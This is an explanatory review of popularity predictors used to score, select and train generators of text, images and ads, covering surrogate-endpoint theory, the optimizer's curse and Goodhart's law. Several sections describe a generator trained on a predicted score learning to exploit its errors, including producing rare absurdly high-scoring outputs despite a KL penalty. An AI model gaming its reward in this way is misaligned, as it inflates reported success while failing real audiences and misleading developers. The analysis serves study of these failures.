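# Popularity predictors as judges of generated content: validity, bias and what happens when generators are optimised against them

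## What a popularity predictor is and how it comes to judge generated content

A popularity predictor is a model trained on recorded audience reactions, such as likes, clicks, views, votes or citations, to estimate how popular an item will be. The item may be a headline, photograph, song, comment or research paper. Researchers first built these models to study social media and to help people choose what to post. They now also use them to judge the output of generators, the AI models that produce text, images or music, with the predicted score standing in for reactions that no real audience has yet given.

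The usual way to measure the real reaction is an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions and compares what they do. Because the assignment is random, a large enough gap in the results must come from the versions. The news publisher Upworthy ran 32,487 such tests between January 2013 and April 2015. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces one for an article about gas fracking in New York. A sober headline about the state's water supply drew 15 clicks in 2,675 impressions (an impression is one showing to one reader), and a headline that named Yoko Ono drew 34 clicks in 2,734. The click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks divided by impressions, was 0.56% for the first headline and 1.24% for the second.

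To learn this, Upworthy had to show the weaker headline to thousands of readers. Ye and colleagues also point out that news goes stale within a day or two, so the result can come too late to use. A generator makes the problem worse because it can write fifty headlines as easily as two. Testing fifty at Upworthy's usual rate would take well over 100,000 impressions. Asking a few people to guess the winner does not help much either. When Ye and colleagues showed survey respondents pairs of headlines with significantly different CTRs, they did no better than chance.

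### Early work on photographs

Much of the method comes from research on photographs. In *What Makes an Image Popular?*, Khosla, Das Sarma and Hamid (2014) asked whether one could predict a picture's views before its owner uploaded it. Using about 2.3 million images from Flickr, they compared information from the picture itself (colours, textures, objects) with what they called social cues, such as the owner's number of contacts, the average views of the owner's other photographs, and the number of tags.

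They measured success by rank correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely the predicted order of the items matches the actual order. At 1 the two orders are identical, and at 0 the prediction carries no information about the outcome. In a collection of photographs drawn from some 400,000 owners, predictions from the picture alone scored 0.31, those from the social cues alone 0.77 and those from both together 0.81. Within the photographs of a single owner, the picture was the better predictor, scoring 0.40 against 0.21 for the social cues. A predictor can therefore reach a high correlation while hardly using the picture, and much of the later work on building predictors is an attempt to prevent that.

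### Building a predictor

Building a popularity predictor starts with collecting items and the reactions they received. Ding, Ma and Wang (2019) gathered more than 200 million Instagram posts for *Intrinsic Image Popularity Assessment*. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner source, a Facebook tool that lets advertisers try several texts for one ad while the image and the targeted audience stay the same.

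Raw counts need normalising before a model can learn much from them. A photograph that has been online for three years has had longer to gather views than one posted last week, and a celebrity's dull picture can get more views than a stranger's good one. Khosla and colleagues corrected for time by dividing views by the period since upload, and took logarithms because the counts ran from zero to 2.5 million. Other researchers correct for the account. In *Neural Image Popularity Assessment with Retrieval-augmented Transformer*, Ji, Park and colleagues (2023) divide the likes on an account's past picture by the average for its other posts within a month, so a value of 1.5 means 50% more likes than usual.

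The target, which is what the model learns to predict, can be a number such as the logarithm of views, a label, or the winner of a pair. *Salienteye* (2020), a study of Instagram photographs, labels a photo popular if its likes fall in the top third for the same account over the month before and the month after, and unpopular if they fall in the bottom third. Jiang and colleagues found that a model trained on CTR values was worse at ordering similar ad texts than one trained on pairs. Ji and colleagues trained a network on photographs, and it picked the more-liked of two pictures 68.7% of the time after training on the logarithm of likes and 79.5% after training on the relative likes within a pair.

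Pairs let the builder hold distracting factors constant. The two items in a matched pair are alike in account, topic and time, and differ mainly in the content under study. Ding and colleagues came close to this by requiring both pictures to come from the same user within ten days, with identical hashtags and mentions of other accounts and captions of at most six words. One picture also had to have clearly more likes than the other. This left about 2.5 million pairs. They did not match the subject of the pictures, so a model could still learn that selfies get more likes than pictures of meals.

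### Learning from pairs

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a strength, here the predictor's score *r*, and ties the chance of winning to the difference in strength. For two versions A and B in the same context *x* (the same ad, say):

$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]}}$$

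Equal scores give each version a 50% chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training consists of adjusting the model so that the recorded winners become probable. For each pair with winner *w* and loser *l*, the model incurs a loss

$$L = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,w) - r(x,l)]}}$$

and the training procedure lowers the average loss over all pairs. If the winner already leads by one point, the loss is 0.31. If the model has the pair the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is nearly three times as strong. Jiang and colleagues fitted their predictor in this way to about 7 million pairs of ad texts, and Ding and colleagues used the same logistic form for photographs.

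Once trained, the model can score a single item on its own. But the formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change its predictions, and a score of 7 does not correspond to any particular number of clicks. If the two items in every training pair share a context, training also does not determine how a shoe ad's score compares with a restaurant ad's.

### Testing on held-out data

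A model can memorise its training items, so builders test it on held-out data, which are real items they kept out of training. Ding and colleagues reserved 50,000 pairs for choosing among versions of the model and another 50,000 for the final test. Ye and colleagues also removed test experiments whose headlines appeared in the training set, because Upworthy sometimes tested a headline twice.

With pairs, the natural measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the predictor gives the more popular item the higher score, where chance is 50%. A predictor can do well on correlation and much less well on pairwise accuracy. Ding and colleagues trained one network on matched pairs and another to predict raw likes from the picture together with follower counts and similar facts. The second network's predictions correlated at 0.80 with real likes, but it ordered only 66.5% of the matched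 pairs correctly, compared with 76.65% for the network trained on pairs.

Accuracy figures from different studies are not directly comparable because the pairs differ in difficulty. Ji and colleagues kept only pairs in which one picture had at least twice the likes of the other. Jiang and colleagues, who report no such minimum gap, reached about 57% on pairs of ads that differed only in wording. Human accuracy gives some idea of the difficulty, at least for photographs. The 30 students in Ding and colleagues' study averaged 66.6% individually and reached 72.4% by majority vote, while the 22 Instagram users in Ji and colleagues' study averaged 58.7%. The comparison with humans in Ji and colleagues' study somewhat favours the model, which could use the account's earlier pictures and their likes.

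### What popularity leaves out

Engagement is any recorded action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment, share or time spent watching. Popularity is how much engagement an item collects, so it depends on which action one counts. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) relays the company's account that clicks fell at first but more users stayed in the long run. Advertisers mostly care about purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a steady signal, so Jiang and colleagues used click-through rate (CTR) as a proxy.

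Quality is different from popularity. Cunningham and colleagues define a quality metric as a score that depends on the item and not on who is looking at it, and for which a higher value is clearly better or clearly worse, as with informativeness or toxicity. For photographs, the link between quality and popularity can be very weak. When Ji and colleagues ran a well-known model of visual beauty on their Instagram pairs, it picked the more-liked picture 51.6% of the time, and a model of technical image quality did so 52.8% of the time.

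Stated preference, finally, is what people say they want when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared it with engagement in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For 806 Twitter users, they collected the ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of them without being told which were which. The engagement-based selection was angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24, but users did not prefer the political tweets it contained. A model could therefore predict engagement with those tweets perfectly and still be a poor guide to what their readers wanted to see.

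In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) heard much the same from 20 young Americans who wanted reliable news but engaged with unreliable posts. They chose participants who showed this gap, so their study helps explain it but can't show how common it is.

### Chatbots and simulated audiences

A general chatbot asked for its opinion is easy to confuse with a popularity predictor. Its training text includes a great deal about what people like, but it hasn't been fitted to the recorded reactions of the audience in question. Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches on Upworthy's headline tests, where the task was to pick the headline with the highest click-through rate and random guessing succeeded 33% of the time. GPT-4 succeeded 38% of the time when simply asked, and at most 40% with a few solved examples in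 the prompt. A plain linear regression trained on the results of some 12,000 earlier tests reached 46%. These results are for 2024 chatbots and are weak evidence of how a current one would do. There is still reason to expect training on an audience's past reactions to help, because tastes differ between audiences and those reactions are evidence of what this one likes.

The other is a simulated audience. The researcher prompts a language model to play many users with different ages, interests and habits, and adds up their simulated likes. The total depends on which users the researcher chose to include. A predictor involves no such choice, because its training data come from whoever happened to react. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trained predictor alongside a simulated audience and a separate rating of content quality to assess generated comments.

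### Reporting, selecting and training

The least demanding use of a predictor is to report its score as a result. A developer generates a few hundred images with each of two systems, scores them all and publishes the averages. *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Khurana, Singla and colleagues, 2025) ranks image generators in much the same way. Errors on single images matter little here, since overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, but the comparison requires a predictor that does not systematically favour one system's style.

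Best-of-n selection means generating *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. In an early demonstration, Ji and colleagues generated several pictures of the celebrity Kendall Jenner with the image generator Stable Diffusion and ranked them by predicted popularity, using her past posts as a guide. They report no real likes for the pictures, so the example doesn't show whether the method works. A predictor whose errors average out to zero can still select badly. Candidates for the same prompt resemble each other, and a model that can separate pictures with a twofold gap in likes may fail on more similar ones. Errors also don't cancel out in selection, because overrated candidates are more likely to be chosen, and adding candidates creates more chances for a bad overestimate to win.

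The predictor can also train the generator, in which case engineers call it a reward model. Over many rounds, the generator writes a text, receives a score and shifts slightly towards whatever scored well. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces the practice in advertising to Hughes and colleagues (2019), who rewarded a text generator with predicted CTR. Meta's ad writer, AdLlama (Jiang and colleagues), is a later, large-scale example. Real reactions can replace the predictor's scores, as *RLNVR* (2025) proposes for social media posts, but training then again requires an audience for each round.

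Training demands the most of a predictor because it changes what the generator writes. Selection only picks among texts the generator would have written anyway, whereas training can push the generator towards texts unlike any in the predictor's data and teach it to exploit a small, consistent error in the score. Jiang and colleagues had to subtract a penalty for length because the ads otherwise grew too long. A predictor used for training has to be accurate on texts that don't exist when it is tested, but the 57% accuracy of their predictor was measured on ads written by people.

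## What theory says about replacing an outcome with a predicted score

An editor who scores a new headline wants to know how many readers would click on it if the site showed it to them today. Nobody has observed that number, because the site has not run the headline. Statisticians call it a counterfactual outcome, the result of an action no one has taken. We write $Y(x, c)$ for the reaction that item $x$ would get in context $c$, which includes the account, the audience and the time of posting.

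A predictor learns a different quantity. Its training data consist of items that people chose to publish, and training fits the average reaction to past items that look similar:

$$\hat{m}(z) \approx E[\,Y \mid Z = z\,]$$

Here $Z$ stands for the features the model picks up, such as words, colours or subject. Past items with a given feature may have done well because of who posted them. If skilled photographers use more tags, the model will give higher scores to pictures with more tags, but adding tags to a dull picture won't make it popular. A new item may also lack something that past items with the same features had. A generated headline can have the rhythm and vocabulary of a successful one and still describe a story that makes no sense.

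Held-out data come from the same past as the training data, so a test on them can miss both problems. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 management papers that fitted a model to past data, used it to choose better decisions and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement was a model's prediction. To see how misleading this can be, they simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no placement rule could beat random assignment. With the usual method, they still estimated employment gains of about 60%. A developer who optimises a generator for predicted engagement and then reports the rise in predicted engagement uses the same method.

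### Prentice's conditions

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone scored generated text. A trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked when a test on the surrogate is also a valid test on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* puts the answer as four conditions. For generated content, the treatment is a switch from an old generator to a new one, the surrogate is the predicted score $S$, and the outcome is real engagement $Y$:

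1. The switch changes engagement.
2. The switch changes the score.
3. Engagement depends on the score.
4. Among items with the same score, engagement does not depend on which generator wrote them.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. It requires $P(Y \mid S, G) = P(Y \mid S)$, where $G$ is the generator. Every difference between the generators that matters to an audience has to show up in the score. If the new generator makes more factual errors, or repeats one joke across a hundred posts, and the score doesn't reflect this, the condition fails. A good result on held-out human posts supports only the third condition.

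Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, evidence that a predictor can choose between two headlines by journalists does not establish that it can choose between a journalist's headline and a generated one.

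Few surrogates meet this standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial designers, considers the conditions conceptually important but of limited practical use. Meeting them in a dataset also proves little about causes, because Prentice's model leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, as *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains. In practice, checking the fourth condition requires real engagement data for both generators, and anyone with enough of that data can compare the generators directly.

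### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can also improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats. Patients with more arrhythmias died of heart problems more often, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly raised the risk of cardiac death.

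The same thing can happen with a popularity score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old generator's headlines earn 0.2 percentage points of click-through rate for each point of predicted score. A new generator's headlines gain just as much per point, but their rate is 0.3 percentage points lower at any given score because readers find them slightly off. If switching to the new generator raises the average score from 5 to 6, the predicted click-through rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%, but the real rate falls to 0.9%. Higher-scoring headlines still do better within each generator's output, so a correlation check on either set would not reveal the problem.

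A strong correlation therefore can't exclude the paradox. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), even knowing that the surrogate has a positive causal effect on the outcome is not enough. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele identified three ways the paradox can arise, in an analysis discussed in *Developing retinal biomarkers*. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as in the headline example. A third factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Or the treatment may improve the surrogate only where the surrogate makes no difference, for example when a rewrite makes ads livelier for products whose buyers don't care about lively ads.

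*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher scores must go with better outcomes under each treatment, the treatment must shift the whole distribution of scores upwards, and treated cases must do at least as well as untreated cases with the same score. The last requirement is weaker than Prentice's fourth condition because it allows the new generator to do better than its score suggests. The invented headlines violate this requirement by 0.3 points. The theory doesn't show how often real generators violate it, so that has to be measured in experiments.

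### The best of a hundred candidates

Best-of-n selection leads to disappointment even when the predictor has no bias at all. Measure real popularity $Y$ in standard deviations from the average candidate, so that its mean is 0 and its variance 1, and let the score be

$$S = Y + \varepsilon$$

where the error $\varepsilon$ averages zero, has variance $\sigma^2$ and is independent of $Y$. Assume also that both follow a normal distribution. The correlation between score and popularity is then

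$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}$$

and the scores have a standard deviation of $1/r$. Take $r = 0.62$, which lies between the correlations that Khosla and colleagues obtained from photographs alone and from photographs together with social cues. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.61.

The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages $2.508 / 0.62 = 4.04$. To find out how popular the winner really is, one needs the expected value of $Y$ at a given score. For normal variables this is

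$$E[\,Y \mid S = s\,] = r^2 s = 0.384\,s$$

which gives 1.55 for the winner. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives the following averages:

| Candidates | Winning score | Real popularity of the winner | Real popularity with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 0.95 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 1.55 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.23 | 2.01 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 6.21 | 2.39 | 3.85 |

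The winner is still much better than a random candidate, but it is a mistake to believe its score, because a high score usually reflects both a good item and a lucky error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it appears even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

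The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though by less than first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. Candidates for the same prompt are very alike, so the curse affects them more.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the example, this means multiplying every score by 0.384, which corrects the forecast without changing the ranking. Some predictors already shrink their scores. A model that minimises squared error on plenty of data tends to predict the average outcome for items with the same features, so it would give the winner a score of about 1.55. The figure of 4.04 therefore depends on the score being truth plus independent error. The figure of 1.55 requires only that score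 and popularity be jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.62 among the candidates.

How much selection gains depends on the correlation between predicted scores and outcomes among candidates for the same prompt, which can be much lower than the correlation over all answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with stored reference scores. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts having better answers than others. If the two sets of scores are jointly normal, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation among the candidates, which would be 27% here. Landesberg measured 21%. Part of the shortfall probably comes from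 ties, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and scored both answers the same in two thirds of the pairs.

The gain from selection also depends on how much the candidates differ in quality. In Landesberg's data, only 19% of the variance in the reference scores lay within prompts. If a popularity predictor had the same figures, choosing the highest-scoring of 100 candidates for one prompt would gain about 0.3 standard deviations of overall quality. Using the overall correlation of 0.47 to estimate the gain would give 1.2.

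Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, generalise the formula to separate errors shared by all candidates from errors specific to one. Shared errors cannot change the ranking, so a predictor that overrates every ad for a shoe shop by the same amount can still find the shop's best ad. Hu and Tang also checked the formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best on a small test. With 16 test questions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, and the formula came close to the observed ratios.

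### Why more outputs do not remove bias

A predictor's error can be noise, which varies from item to item and averages out, or bias, which shifts the scores of a whole group of items in the same direction. The difference matters most when a developer uses a predictor to rank generators.

Suppose generators A and B each produce 1,000 outputs, and real audiences would like the two sets equally well. The score has a standard deviation of 1.61, as in the previous example, so comparing one output from each generator gives very weak evidence about which is better. But the average of 1,000 scores has a standard error of 0.05, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.07. An unbiased judge would therefore give the generators average scores within about 0.14 points of each other 95% of the time.

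Now suppose that B has a house style, say short sentences and a closing question, and that the judge gives every output in this style 0.3 points too many. Write $\mu$ for a generator's real average popularity and $b$ for the judge's average error on its output. The expected difference between the average scores is

$$E[\bar{S}_B - \bar{S}_A] = (\mu_B - \mu_A) + (b_B - b_A) = 0 + 0.3$$

The number of outputs does not appear in this formula and affects only the width of the interval around the result. With 1,000 outputs from each generator, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44, and B seems to have won clearly. With 100,000, it runs from 0.29 to 0.31, so the extra outputs make a false result look more certain. Even if audiences preferred A by 0.2 points, B would still come out ahead.

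A second predictor offers only partial protection. If the developer trains it on separate data, it will not repeat the first one's random errors, but it may well have the same bias. Bastani and colleagues showed for decisions in general that when one model chooses and a separately trained model evaluates the choice, the expected overstatement equals the second model's average error on the chosen options. That average can be large even if the model is accurate on past data as a whole. Estimating $b_B - b_A$ requires real reactions to output from both generators, although even a small sample can help.

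### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. One of them, regressional Goodhart, is the selection effect in the previous example. It occurs whenever a score is imperfect, so it affects every predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest of the four to deal with, because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it.

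Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the relationship between score and outcome no longer holds. An example from Bastani and colleagues can be adapted to headlines. Let $t$ measure how sensational a headline is, from 0 to 1. Clicks rise in proportion to $t$ up to 0.99, then fall steeply to zero at $t = 1$, where nobody believes the headline. A straight line fits these data closely, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum number of clicks. But it ranks the most sensational headline highest, predicting 99.5% of the maximum for a headline that gets no clicks. More data of the same kind would not help, since the example already assumes an infinite amount.

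The failure requires a model that cannot represent the sudden drop. More flexible models are not safe either, because engineers constrain them to prevent them from memorising the training data, and the constraint distorts predictions where examples are scarce. *Embedded Agency* describes this version as harder to foresee than the regressional one because the change can be abrupt.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes a feature that correlates with popularity but does not cause it, such as the photographers' tags. Choosing among existing pictures by their number of tags might work quite well, because having many tags is a sign of a careful photographer. Adding thirty tags to a picture breaks that connection, and a generator in training can make such changes freely.

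Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims, such as a spammer who learns how a platform predicts popularity and writes posts that will score well. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the reward itself creates the problem. They call these cobra effects, after a story that the authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Training a generator on a predicted score is partly similar, because the generator is rewarded for the score and there may be easier ways to raise it than pleasing an audience.

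### When very large errors are possible

The calculation for the best of 100 candidates assumed normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. If errors are heavy-tailed, their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve, so huge errors are rare but can't be ignored in a large enough pool.

Suppose we change the earlier example so that one candidate in 1,000, whatever its quality, contains an odd phrase that inflates its score. The inflation varies widely but is always far larger than the ordinary differences between candidates. A pool of 100 probably contains no such candidate, and the winner's expected popularity is 1.41, slightly below the 1.55 in the original example. In a pool of 1,000, the winner's expected popularity falls to 0.74. A pool of 10,000 almost certainly contains several such candidates. The one with the most inflated score wins, and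 on average it is no more popular than a candidate drawn at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when one keeps only items that score above a threshold and raises that threshold without limit. They proved that the average true value of the remaining items returns to that of all items if the score's errors are independent of true value and heavy-tailed, with a tail sufficiently heavier than that of true value. If the errors are independent but have a tail lighter than exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining items grows without bound. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the effect of optimising a score depends on the tail of its error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when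 it does harm.

Kwa and colleagues were chiefly interested in a common safeguard. When engineers train a generator on a score, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. With $U$ for the score, $\pi$ for the new generator and $\pi_0$ for the original, training maximises

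$$E[\,U(\pi)\,] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and a larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the original generator's scores are heavy-tailed, some other generator achieves an average score as high as one likes with a divergence as small as one likes. It does so by producing texts with absurdly high scores slightly more often. If one output in 1,000 gets a score of a million, the average rises by about 1,000, while the other 999 outputs can stay as they were. This result holds whether or not the errors are independent of true value. It shows that such generators exist, not that training will find them.

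Kwa and colleagues measured how heavy the tails of the rewards were in two open reward models for chatbots. They used random text, ordinary generated text and a search for inputs with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found nothing extreme. Popularity predictors may be different, because engagement varies enormously, as view counts did for the photographs Khosla and colleagues studied.

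A heavy tail in real engagement does no harm on its own. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) summarises earlier results showing that, when errors are independent, the score remains a good guide if true value is heavy-tailed and the error is not. If both are heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. Taking logarithms of views or capping the score makes extreme errors less likely, but it also changes the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program that ignores huge losses because its designers capped the reward. A predictor trained on the logarithm of views treats a rise from 10 to 100 views as equal to one from 10,000 to 100,000, which would not suit a publisher that depends on a few big hits.

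The assumption of independence is at least as doubtful as the assumption about tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the predictor is exactly right about every item more than one standard deviation from the average. For the rest, its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet almost all the items with very high scores are overrated ones whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average.

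Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependent errors more systematically. If true value and error are jointly normal and true value varies more than the error, optimisation keeps improving the real outcome. The correlation between score and outcome among the top-scoring items still shrinks towards zero, so a developer who checks only those items might wrongly conclude that selection had achieved nothing. In another example, where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is low, optimisation drives true value down to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and true value explains why other researchers saw real quality fall under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed.

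## How far popularity can be predicted from content at all

Even a predictor with complete information about an item would get some outcomes wrong, because popularity also depends on who happens to see the item first and how they react. The calculations for best-of-n selection counted any gap between score and popularity as the predictor's error, but better models and more data can't remove whatever part of the gap is due to luck. Researchers have tried to estimate that part by showing the same content to several separate audiences and by measuring how accurately very large models predict popularity.

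### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. The site assigned each person at random to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the social influence condition, they also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The site divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The researchers could therefore observe eight histories of the same market instead of the usual one.

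A song's quality was measured by its share of downloads in the independent condition. Better songs did better on average in the eight worlds, but the same song could succeed in one world and fail in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A song's market share differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group, so the differences were not due only to which people were in each world.

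Salganik and colleagues also varied the strength of the social influence. Their first experiment showed the songs in a grid in random order, and their second listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In the second experiment, the popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and it was harder to predict which songs they would be. The best songs were the least predictable in terms of market share, which is a problem for anyone using a predictor to find hits.

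Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. But their participants knew nothing about the bands, which may have made them rely more on the download counts. Either way, a predictor's training data come from only one world. Luck explains some of the winners' success in both the training and held-out data, so even a perfect judge of quality would make errors on the test.

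Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found a similar effect on a working social news site. They randomly gave comments an artificial first vote, up or down. Seeing a positive vote made people 32% more likely to vote positively, and it raised the comments' final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct the negative votes, so those had little lasting effect. The size of the herding effect depended on the topic and on whether people were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Because the votes were assigned at random, the comments' wording can't explain the 25% increase. A model trained to predict the final ratings from the text alone would still fit that increase to features of the wording, because the text is its only input.

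### Skill and luck on Twitter

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, put the problem in terms of skill and luck. Skill here covers everything stable that helps an item succeed, such as its quality and its appeal in a given context. Luck is whatever remains. If $S$ is success and $Q$ is skill, the fraction of the variation that luck accounts for is

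$$F = \frac{E[\,\mathrm{Var}(S \mid Q)\,]}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = 1 - R^2$$

where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the best possible predictions explain. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and an $R^2$ of 0 means that one could do just as well by guessing the average every time.

This can be converted into pairwise accuracy. If scores and outcomes are jointly normal with correlation $r = \sqrt{R^2}$, the chance of picking the more popular of two random items is

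$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If luck accounts for half of the variation, a judge with perfect knowledge of skill picks the winner of a pair 75% of the time. A judge with an $R^2$ of 0.05 picks the winner 57% of the time, which is also the accuracy Jiang and colleagues reached with ad texts.

Martin and colleagues tested how well retweets can be predicted in practice, using 852 million tweets with links, posted by about 51 million users in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks and predicted the number of retweets in the last. The content features included the website, subject category, topic and posting time, plus the average number of retweets that earlier tweets with the same link had received. With these, $R^2$ stayed well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it close to 0.2. Adding the user's average number of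 past retweets raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 on the tweets for which every feature was available. That average alone did almost as well as all the features together.

Content could explain more than 0.05, because a topic label is a crude summary of an article and a current language model can read all of it. The link's record is stronger evidence because it should reflect whatever attracts people to the article, whether or not a model can recognise it. But that record also depends on who shared the link before, and it leaves out the wording of the new tweet. Accounts in the data had up to 76 million followers, so differences between accounts could easily obscure differences between links.

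Martin and colleagues then used a simulation to test how much luck alone affects an item's success. They built a network of 7 million users in which each person who shares an item passes it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability. This let them start the same item from the same user 1,000 times and measure how much the results varied. When all items were equally contagious, at a level that matched real Twitter data, perfect knowledge of the starting conditions gave an $R^2$ of 0.93. When contagiousness varied between items by 15% of its average, $R^2$ fell to 0.60. Differences in quality probably make success harder to predict because highly contagious items produce large cascades, and the size of large cascades varies a great deal from one run to the next.

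Small errors in judging quality also made predictions much less accurate. In one setting, increasing the error in estimated contagiousness from 20% to 30% lowered $R^2$ from 0.8 to below 0.6. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that these figures depend on a simplified network and on a measure that is sensitive to a few enormous cascades. The figures make a hard limit on $R^2$ below 1 very plausible, but we can't use them to locate that limit for a particular platform.

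### Why early reactions help so much

Many studies report much better predictions than these because their models use data on how an item did at first, which Martin and colleagues call "peeking". A film's opening-weekend sales, for example, predict its total box office well, but they don't exist yet when the script is being written.

Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, show how much the early reactions contribute. They followed public photographs uploaded to Facebook in June 2013 for 28 days and asked whether a photo with *k* reshares would go on to reach 2*k*. Cascade sizes roughly follow a power law with exponent $\alpha \approx 2$, so the median final size of photos that reach *k* reshares is

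$$2^{1/(\alpha - 1)}\,k \approx 2k$$

and a random guess is right half the time. For 150,572 photos with at least five reshares, the model's accuracy depended on the information it had:

| Information available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photo and caption | 55.8% |
| Original poster, including early views of the post | 63.7% |
| Timing of the first five reshares and related views | 78.0% |
| Everything, including who reshared and how the photo spread | 79.5% |

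The content features were again crude, such as whether the photo showed food or had text on it. The test also left out photos with fewer than five reshares, so it can't show how much the content helped a photo reach five.

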